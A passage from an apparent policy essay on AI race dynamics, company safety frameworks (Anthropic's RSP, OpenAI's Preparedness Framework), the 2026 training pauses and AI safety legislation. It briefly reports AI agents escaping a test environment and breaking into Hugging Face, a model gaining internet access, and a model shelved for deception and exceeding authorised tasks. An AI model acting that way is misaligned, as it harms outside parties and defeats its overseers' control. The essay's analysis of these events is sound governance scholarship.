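Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move, but the result was borderline (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each participant's first move. The effect of the rival's move is also somewhat uncertain. In the type of statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, its coefficient was less than half as large (p = 0.057).

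These patterns came from exploring the data, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race. No one played alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Participants also had only a few pounds at stake, which makes it easier to gamble than it would be for someone responsible for a company.

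The copying suggests that carelessness could spread between companies even if none of them initially wanted to take risks, and care might spread the same way. In a simulation based on the experiment, when the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival, much like a conditional commitment. When the maximum risk was 60%, the most successful strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy.

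AI systems may increasingly make such choices for companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Do customers and insurers reward safety?

An important objection to the race model is that it leaves out competition on safety. Customers avoid products that harm them, insurers charge more to cover careless firms, and a scandal can destroy a company's reputation. If these pressures were strong enough, the most careful company would win, and competition would make AI safer.

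Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent them. The three companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index also make some of the most capable and widely used models, so spending on safety has not driven them out of the market. But this doesn't show that customers are rewarding them for it, because success may have given these companies the money to hire safety researchers.

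The car market offers a precedent, since it eventually rewarded safety, but only after people had died. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The scandal led to lawsuits and a criminal trial and badly damaged Ford's reputation. By 1990, the *New York Times* was reporting on carmakers that used safety to sell their cars. This worked partly because buyers were protecting themselves and their families. Drivers have less reason to pay extra for a car that is safer for pedestrians.

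The same distinction applies to AI. The market works best against harms that fall on the customer, happen often and are easy to trace. A business will leave a supplier whose model invents facts, deletes files or leaks confidential documents. Businesses can also compare products before buying and sue if something goes wrong. Insurers can estimate the cost of such failures from past claims and offer lower premiums to companies that take precautions. For these harms, competition probably does make products safer.

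Reputation works less well as a check when the victims are not the AI company's customers. A person who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud was probably never a customer, and may not know which model the criminal used. Companies that suffer a break-in have a better chance of finding out, and they can afford lawyers. Yet Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. An accident can hurt a company's reputation only if the public learns about it, which gives companies a reason to keep accidents quiet.

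A less careful company can gain business from customers who want to cause harm and from honest customers annoyed by safeguards. The platform that gave scientists covert access to American models responded to Anthropic's bans by sending its biology questions to more permissive models. A medical researcher might also switch to a less strict model if questions about a toxin set off a classifier.

Market incentives to prevent a disaster are weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost the world $20 trillion. A precaution that prevents a 1% chance of that disaster is worth $200 billion to the world but at most $10 billion to the company. If the precaution would delay a product and cost the company $30 billion in sales, a company that cares only about profit will skip it. Insurance doesn't solve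 this problem, since an insurer also has limited funds and will cap its payouts. Insurers also have no past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. And if an AI permanently took control from people, there might be no court left to award damages.

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would help, but it wouldn't end the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm races: it values profits now over profits later, others share the harm from a disaster, and it wants to beat its rivals. Making developers pay would address only the second reason.

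Stafford and colleagues analysed a version of their model in which a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. Their main results still held, because each state still wanted to win. The experiment is consistent with this. If a setback occurred, the winner lost everything and nobody else was harmed, yet participants made unsafe moves more than half the time, even when the risk could reach 90%.

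Governments could reward careful developers more than the market does. Han and coauthors have modelled how rewarding careful developers and punishing careless ones changes the course of a race between them. A government could, for example, buy AI only from companies that pass independent safety tests. Safety would then be profitable even when the people it protects are not customers, as long as the tests measured the right dangers and companies could not easily game them.

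## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

Until governments reward careful developers or force the others to improve, the main limits on frontier AI are companies' promises about their own conduct. Some of these commitments are conditional on competitors' promises, while others are unilateral and apply whatever competitors do. A company that keeps a unilateral commitment may fall behind rivals that promised nothing. A conditional commitment avoids this problem, but it can lapse when a rival becomes careless, which is when caution is most needed.

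Anthropic also calls the if-then rules in its safety framework "conditional", but such a rule is still unilateral if it applies regardless of what competitors do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

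Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause, although it looked unilateral. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, greatly broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The promise was now conditional, but many people still thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

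After the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four lapses in meeting its smaller requirements. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area did not establish the promised buffer between current models and the danger threshold. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk. It then loosened two of the requirements it had missed. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are worse and nobody could measure the buffer reliably.

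Anthropic kept a more expensive promise in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and describes the cost as reasonable. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard so that its defenses no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

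Anthropic had promised in its old safety policy that, once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers, it would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that it was relying on subjective judgements. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in a new version of the policy.

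### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February, removed the language that had implied a pause. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all developers took a burdensome precaution, but a developer that acted alone would bear the burden and achieve little. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

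It gave three further reasons. First, tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

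Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any company that judges its own compliance with a costly rule has the same incentive.

The collective-action argument depends on how much good a company does by staying at the frontier. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a fourth, careless one has a 20% chance, and a fifth cannot get its risk below 10%. If the fifth developer pauses, the total risk is about 22%. If it continues, the total is about 30%. To offset the risk it adds, its research and example would have to reduce the careless developer's risk from 20% to about 11%. A leading company might have that much influence, but Anthropic's argument requires evidence of this, and the policy offers very little.

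### What the new policy requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its unilateral commitments include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding and would require, for example, security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights of the most dangerous models. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

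An appendix to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would trigger further commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research.

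| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
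| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These may all fail to apply in a close race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build a highly capable model, and one of the competitors has weak safeguards. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and the second scenario requires *every* relevant competitor to be careful. This situation is probably the most likely one, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart and none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index scored higher than D+ for existential safety.

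Anthropic would still have to publish a Risk Report, which it does every three to six months, and explain why the benefits justified going ahead. If its argument relied heavily on the risks other companies were already creating, the chief executive could not approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic would also have to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any other situation. The policy now also includes a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so, but nobody could show that it had broken this statement of intent.

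The new policy also changes what a company does when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If two companies adopted the new policy and neither could see inside the other, both could wait indefinitely for proof that the other was careful, whereas under the old policy both would keep strong safeguards until they had proof that the other was careless. In the simulation based on the race experiment, the most successful strategy at the highest level of risk was to start safe and then copy the rival. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still copies its rivals but no longer starts safe on the most expensive safeguards.

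Later versions made smaller changes, some of them stricter. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the reviewer. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes something from a public report. It also guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

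### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. An actual pause would have been a convincing sign that the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. But Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so the loss seemed smaller to them than to other critics.

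They also worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy could now weaken their own promises without copying its new reports. If competition was the problem, Anthropic should also have been campaigning harder for regulation. It could have made some inexpensive unilateral promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it released its most capable models. Most of the new measures rely on Anthropic to set its own goals, grade its own progress and decide what to keep secret.

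Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause later, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards, and that no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

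The case for candour is persuasive, but it also supports the sceptics. Even Anthropic, which later earned the highest score in the AI Safety Index, concluded that it could not keep its most important promise unilaterally.

Anthropic has since met some of its new goals. By April it had launched its research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. It had compared the system with the outside researchers it pays to find such weaknesses. The goals were not binding, and Anthropic had chosen them to be achievable, but they were specific enough for the public to notice if the company missed one.

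### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows for careless competitors. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

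A clause in the April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions make more sense for misuse than for accidents. If anyone can already download a model that helps people make a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little danger, because an attacker needs only one. But each developer's AI could escape or do harm independently. If a rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI has a 1% chance, the total chance of a disaster is about 21%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is just below 20%, its safeguards are still better than the rival's, but the total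 is almost 36%. A promise to have stronger safeguards than a rival means very little if the rival has none.

The trigger may already have occurred, since Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, for instance, has almost no protection against misuse. Yet OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 making its rules stricter. It announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, and the future of the clause was still unsettled on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that OpenAI was still working on new rules on that date. OpenAI wanted developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its long-term aim was a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants.

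### The pauses of 2026

If commercial pressure always won, companies would not delay valuable models voluntarily. In the second half of 2026 they did so several times.

| Date | What the company did | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra | Until safeguards were ready | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible rating |
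| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Indefinitely | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

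OpenAI's slowdown of 7 August is the best evidence that a written policy can restrain a company. Its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model needs only a general goal to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had written this requirement 16 months earlier and applied it to an unreleased model whose abilities outsiders could not have measured. However, the rule did not keep the model off the market for long, since customers were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn.

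Policy explains less of the wider pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for urgency, the breach at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the breach. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the pause to the model that had escaped from its test environment. The framework required safeguards for Astra, but it had not prevented the escape. OpenAI responded with tighter controls, including new monitoring that continues to require extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the increase at about 20%.

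Another incident caused the September pause. OpenAI then adopted stricter controls, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training no longer has live internet access. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem it found in its own tests before anyone was harmed. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards, and that the *Wall Street Journal* had described increased deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Cancelling a nearly finished product is expensive, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and kept its place among the leaders.

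Outside scrutiny probably mattered too, although its effect is harder to isolate. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July breach secret once another company had been attacked, and by August customers, journalists and officials were watching how it responded. Employees can also apply pressure, because they know about problems outsiders cannot see and can resign in protest.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic says no such trigger prompted its decision in November to delay training. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei says the company acted proactively and not because of a security incident. He says it wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is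 a little over twice that far behind the leaders.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was serious about the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. This voluntary wait was still much shorter than the perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested a law should require across the industry.

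Anthropic was under heavy pressure at the time of the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI company. Nothing in the three scenarios of its policy clearly required the delay. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had reserved, so the delay is better evidence of its leaders' views, and perhaps its critics' influence, than of the policy's strength.

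Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The delay did not cause a sell-off, but one morning's trading is not enough to tell what investors thought of the delay itself. They might have reacted very differently to a longer delay, or to one that let a competitor win Anthropic's customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that restraint will spread through a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which often then take more interest in it. Safety frameworks give this idea some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, and 11 companies eventually followed Anthropic. But weaker promises can spread too. OpenAI added its clause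 about careless rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying near the front to have the most influence, Anthropic pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safeguards. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate, and so thinks that spreading them doesn't make up for the added competition. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set a good example without leading. The argument for staying in front therefore depends on how much additional influence the leader has, which nobody has measured.

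### Promises made together

Companies can avoid some of the disadvantage of acting alone by making the same promise at the same time. In 2023, leading American developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they did not describe, but the public could not tell them apart from companies that had ignored the promise.

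At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress just before the deadline, citing the framework it had introduced in December 2023. But Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published one when the AI Safety Index appeared in 2026.

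The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, and its 2026 decision to stop promising a pause is hard to reconcile with them. A company can also keep this kind of promise by setting its thresholds high.

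The most recent collective promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

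Fixed dates are an improvement on the earlier promises, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. It is much harder to check whether the auditor is independent and sees everything that matters. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The government could still put pressure on the company, since it is a major customer and could propose binding rules. But it wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which may limit how hard it pushes. The Accord also does not cover developers that have not signed it.

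### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now argue for shared limits on the pace of development. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the others, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or how a company would pass them.

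Antitrust law is a legal obstacle to a contract between leading companies to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court might see an agreement to delay new models as an ordinary cartel, because it would leave customers with worse products for longer.

AI companies that agree to slow down for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies defending such an agreement would be making a very similar argument, that competition itself was endangering the public.

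The law allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share safety research or develop common tests, since these do not stop anyone from releasing a product. A company can also slow down on its own and hope that the others follow, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm responds to what it sees its rival doing. Anthropic's policy is similar in that its commitments depend on evidence about competitors, not on an agreement with them. But the companies would need to observe one another closely, and a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same could look to a regulator like an invitation to collude.

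A government could remove the obstacle by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by setting the pace itself. With an exemption, companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors, so a public body would need to approve each agreement and check that it dealt with a real risk. The agreements would then no longer be purely voluntary.

### Which promises held

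Most of the promises that companies kept were to produce something specific, such as a published framework, a set of classifiers or a regular report. Companies could pay for these without falling behind competitors, and outsiders could check whether they had delivered. Even the 20% extra computing power that OpenAI needed for monitoring is something a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford.

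Promises to stop have a weaker record. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to choose between pausing and using the escape clause. The strongest counterexample is that OpenAI applied its rule about Critical models, but it could satisfy that rule within weeks and then release the model. Most of the other pauses went beyond what the companies had clearly promised. The two longest-lasting decisions, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to delay Anthropic's next model, still left both companies at the frontier.

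Companies gave up weeks of progress and at least one nearly finished product without a law that required it, which is more restraint than a strict sceptic would have predicted. But no leading developer has yet held back for many months while a less careful rival overtook it, and that is the situation in which the argument for governance depends most on companies keeping their promises.

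## Whether law holds against commercial pressure

A law could make every developer it covers take the same precaution at the same time, which no company can do alone. Sceptics doubt that such a law would survive the companies it was meant to restrain. Their argument runs:

1. Safety rules cost companies money and speed.
2. Companies can influence the rules through lobbying, election spending, expertise and threats to move elsewhere.
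3. Governments want growth and national advantage too, so they are inclined to listen.
4. Therefore rules strict enough to matter will fail.

The first premise is true of almost any rule that changes what a company does, but the cost varies widely. Publishing a safety document is cheap, while a company that holds back a finished model for two months could lose its best customers.

Recent political spending by AI companies and their investors illustrates the second premise. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. But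 the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

Expertise gives companies a less visible kind of influence, because few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put California's law into practice, notes that one of its contributors had since joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another contributor had joined the state office that receives reports of AI accidents. Regulators and companies thus recruit from the same small group, and an official may hesitate to offend a possible future employer. Such moves are no sign of wrongdoing, and the state needs people who know the technology.

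Threats to leave a state over its AI laws are weaker than they sound, because a law can apply to anyone who does business in the state, wherever their offices are. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that California's first frontier AI bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. But New York's law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to register, even though both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

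There is good evidence for the third premise too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the Trump administration has consistently steered AI policy towards deregulation, partly to stay ahead of China. Yet the administration can act against companies' commercial interests when it sees a security threat. In June 2026 it barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

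These premises show that companies will resist strict rules and that governments will often sympathise, but not that the resistance always succeeds. A rule can fail because legislators never pass it, weaken it before passing it, or delay it, or because nobody enforces it.

### Bills that did not become law

California's SB 1047, the most ambitious attempt so far, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

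Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

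A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 focuses on large developers even more than SB 1047 did, so the objection about size does not explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bills differ mainly in that SB 53 demands less of large developers. This fits the sceptics' account better than the governor's, though he may also have believed that SB 1047 was badly designed.

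The accidents of summer 2026 prompted a burst of proposals in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in mid-September: Kennedy's kill switch bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a date for a vote. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to schedule one, in what Solender (2026) called a "rare bipartisan moment".

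Kennedy then asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That month, a Republican objection also blocked Mark Warner's bill to require government review of AI models. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

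A single objection is weak evidence of how most senators would have voted, and the slower negotiations are more informative. Senators from both parties had been working on a bill that *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the most likely route to a law that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

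It is hard to say how much commercial pressure contributed to this. Most bills in Congress fail, and these had only a few weeks before an election. The senators also disagreed about how far the law should go, and they might have disagreed without any lobbying.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Weakening is easier to trace because earlier drafts of bills remain on record. The table compares SB 1047 with an earlier draft of SB 53 and the version of SB 53 that became law, using the California Assembly committee's analysis and material from CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum.

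| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Earlier draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Must be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Protects contractors who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |

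SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that used $1 billion of computing. SB 53 caps that fine at $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes.

The committee says that legislators made the later cuts "to address opposition concerns". It had approved the stronger draft 10–0, so its own members had not demanded the cuts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, opponents including the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI argued that Congress should set a national policy instead. Anthropic supported the bill. One of the bill's sponsors told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final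 amendments.

One of the cuts, to the reporting rules, mattered within a year. The final law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but legislators had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state decided that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one. Near misses are among the best sources of information about future accidents, and this law mostly lets companies decide whether to report them to the state.

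Another cut weakened protection for employees, the people most likely to know about a near miss. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a hidden problem would have to rely on older California law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law but not necessarily those who report dangers that break no law. This is the main criticism in Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

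New York followed a similar path. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required independent evaluations, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only on condition that it be amended. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the amendments brought it close to California's law.

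Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows California's in most respects. But it also makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. A light law can therefore be a first step toward a stricter one as well as a final compromise. Once companies had accepted the basic framework in two large states, Illinois was able to add a requirement they had successfully resisted before.

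Companies can also shape a law by writing the first draft. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". Companies have every right to propose bills, and this one was only a draft, but regulatory capture could happen this way without a bribe or even a bad motive. Overworked legislators start from a text written by the company that knows most about the subject, and that company is unlikely to propose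 a rule it would find hard to keep.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission argued that companies could not be expected to comply before the necessary technical standards were ready.

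That was a real problem because the standards bodies were badly behind schedule. A government under less pressure might have solved it by finishing the standards or publishing temporary ones.

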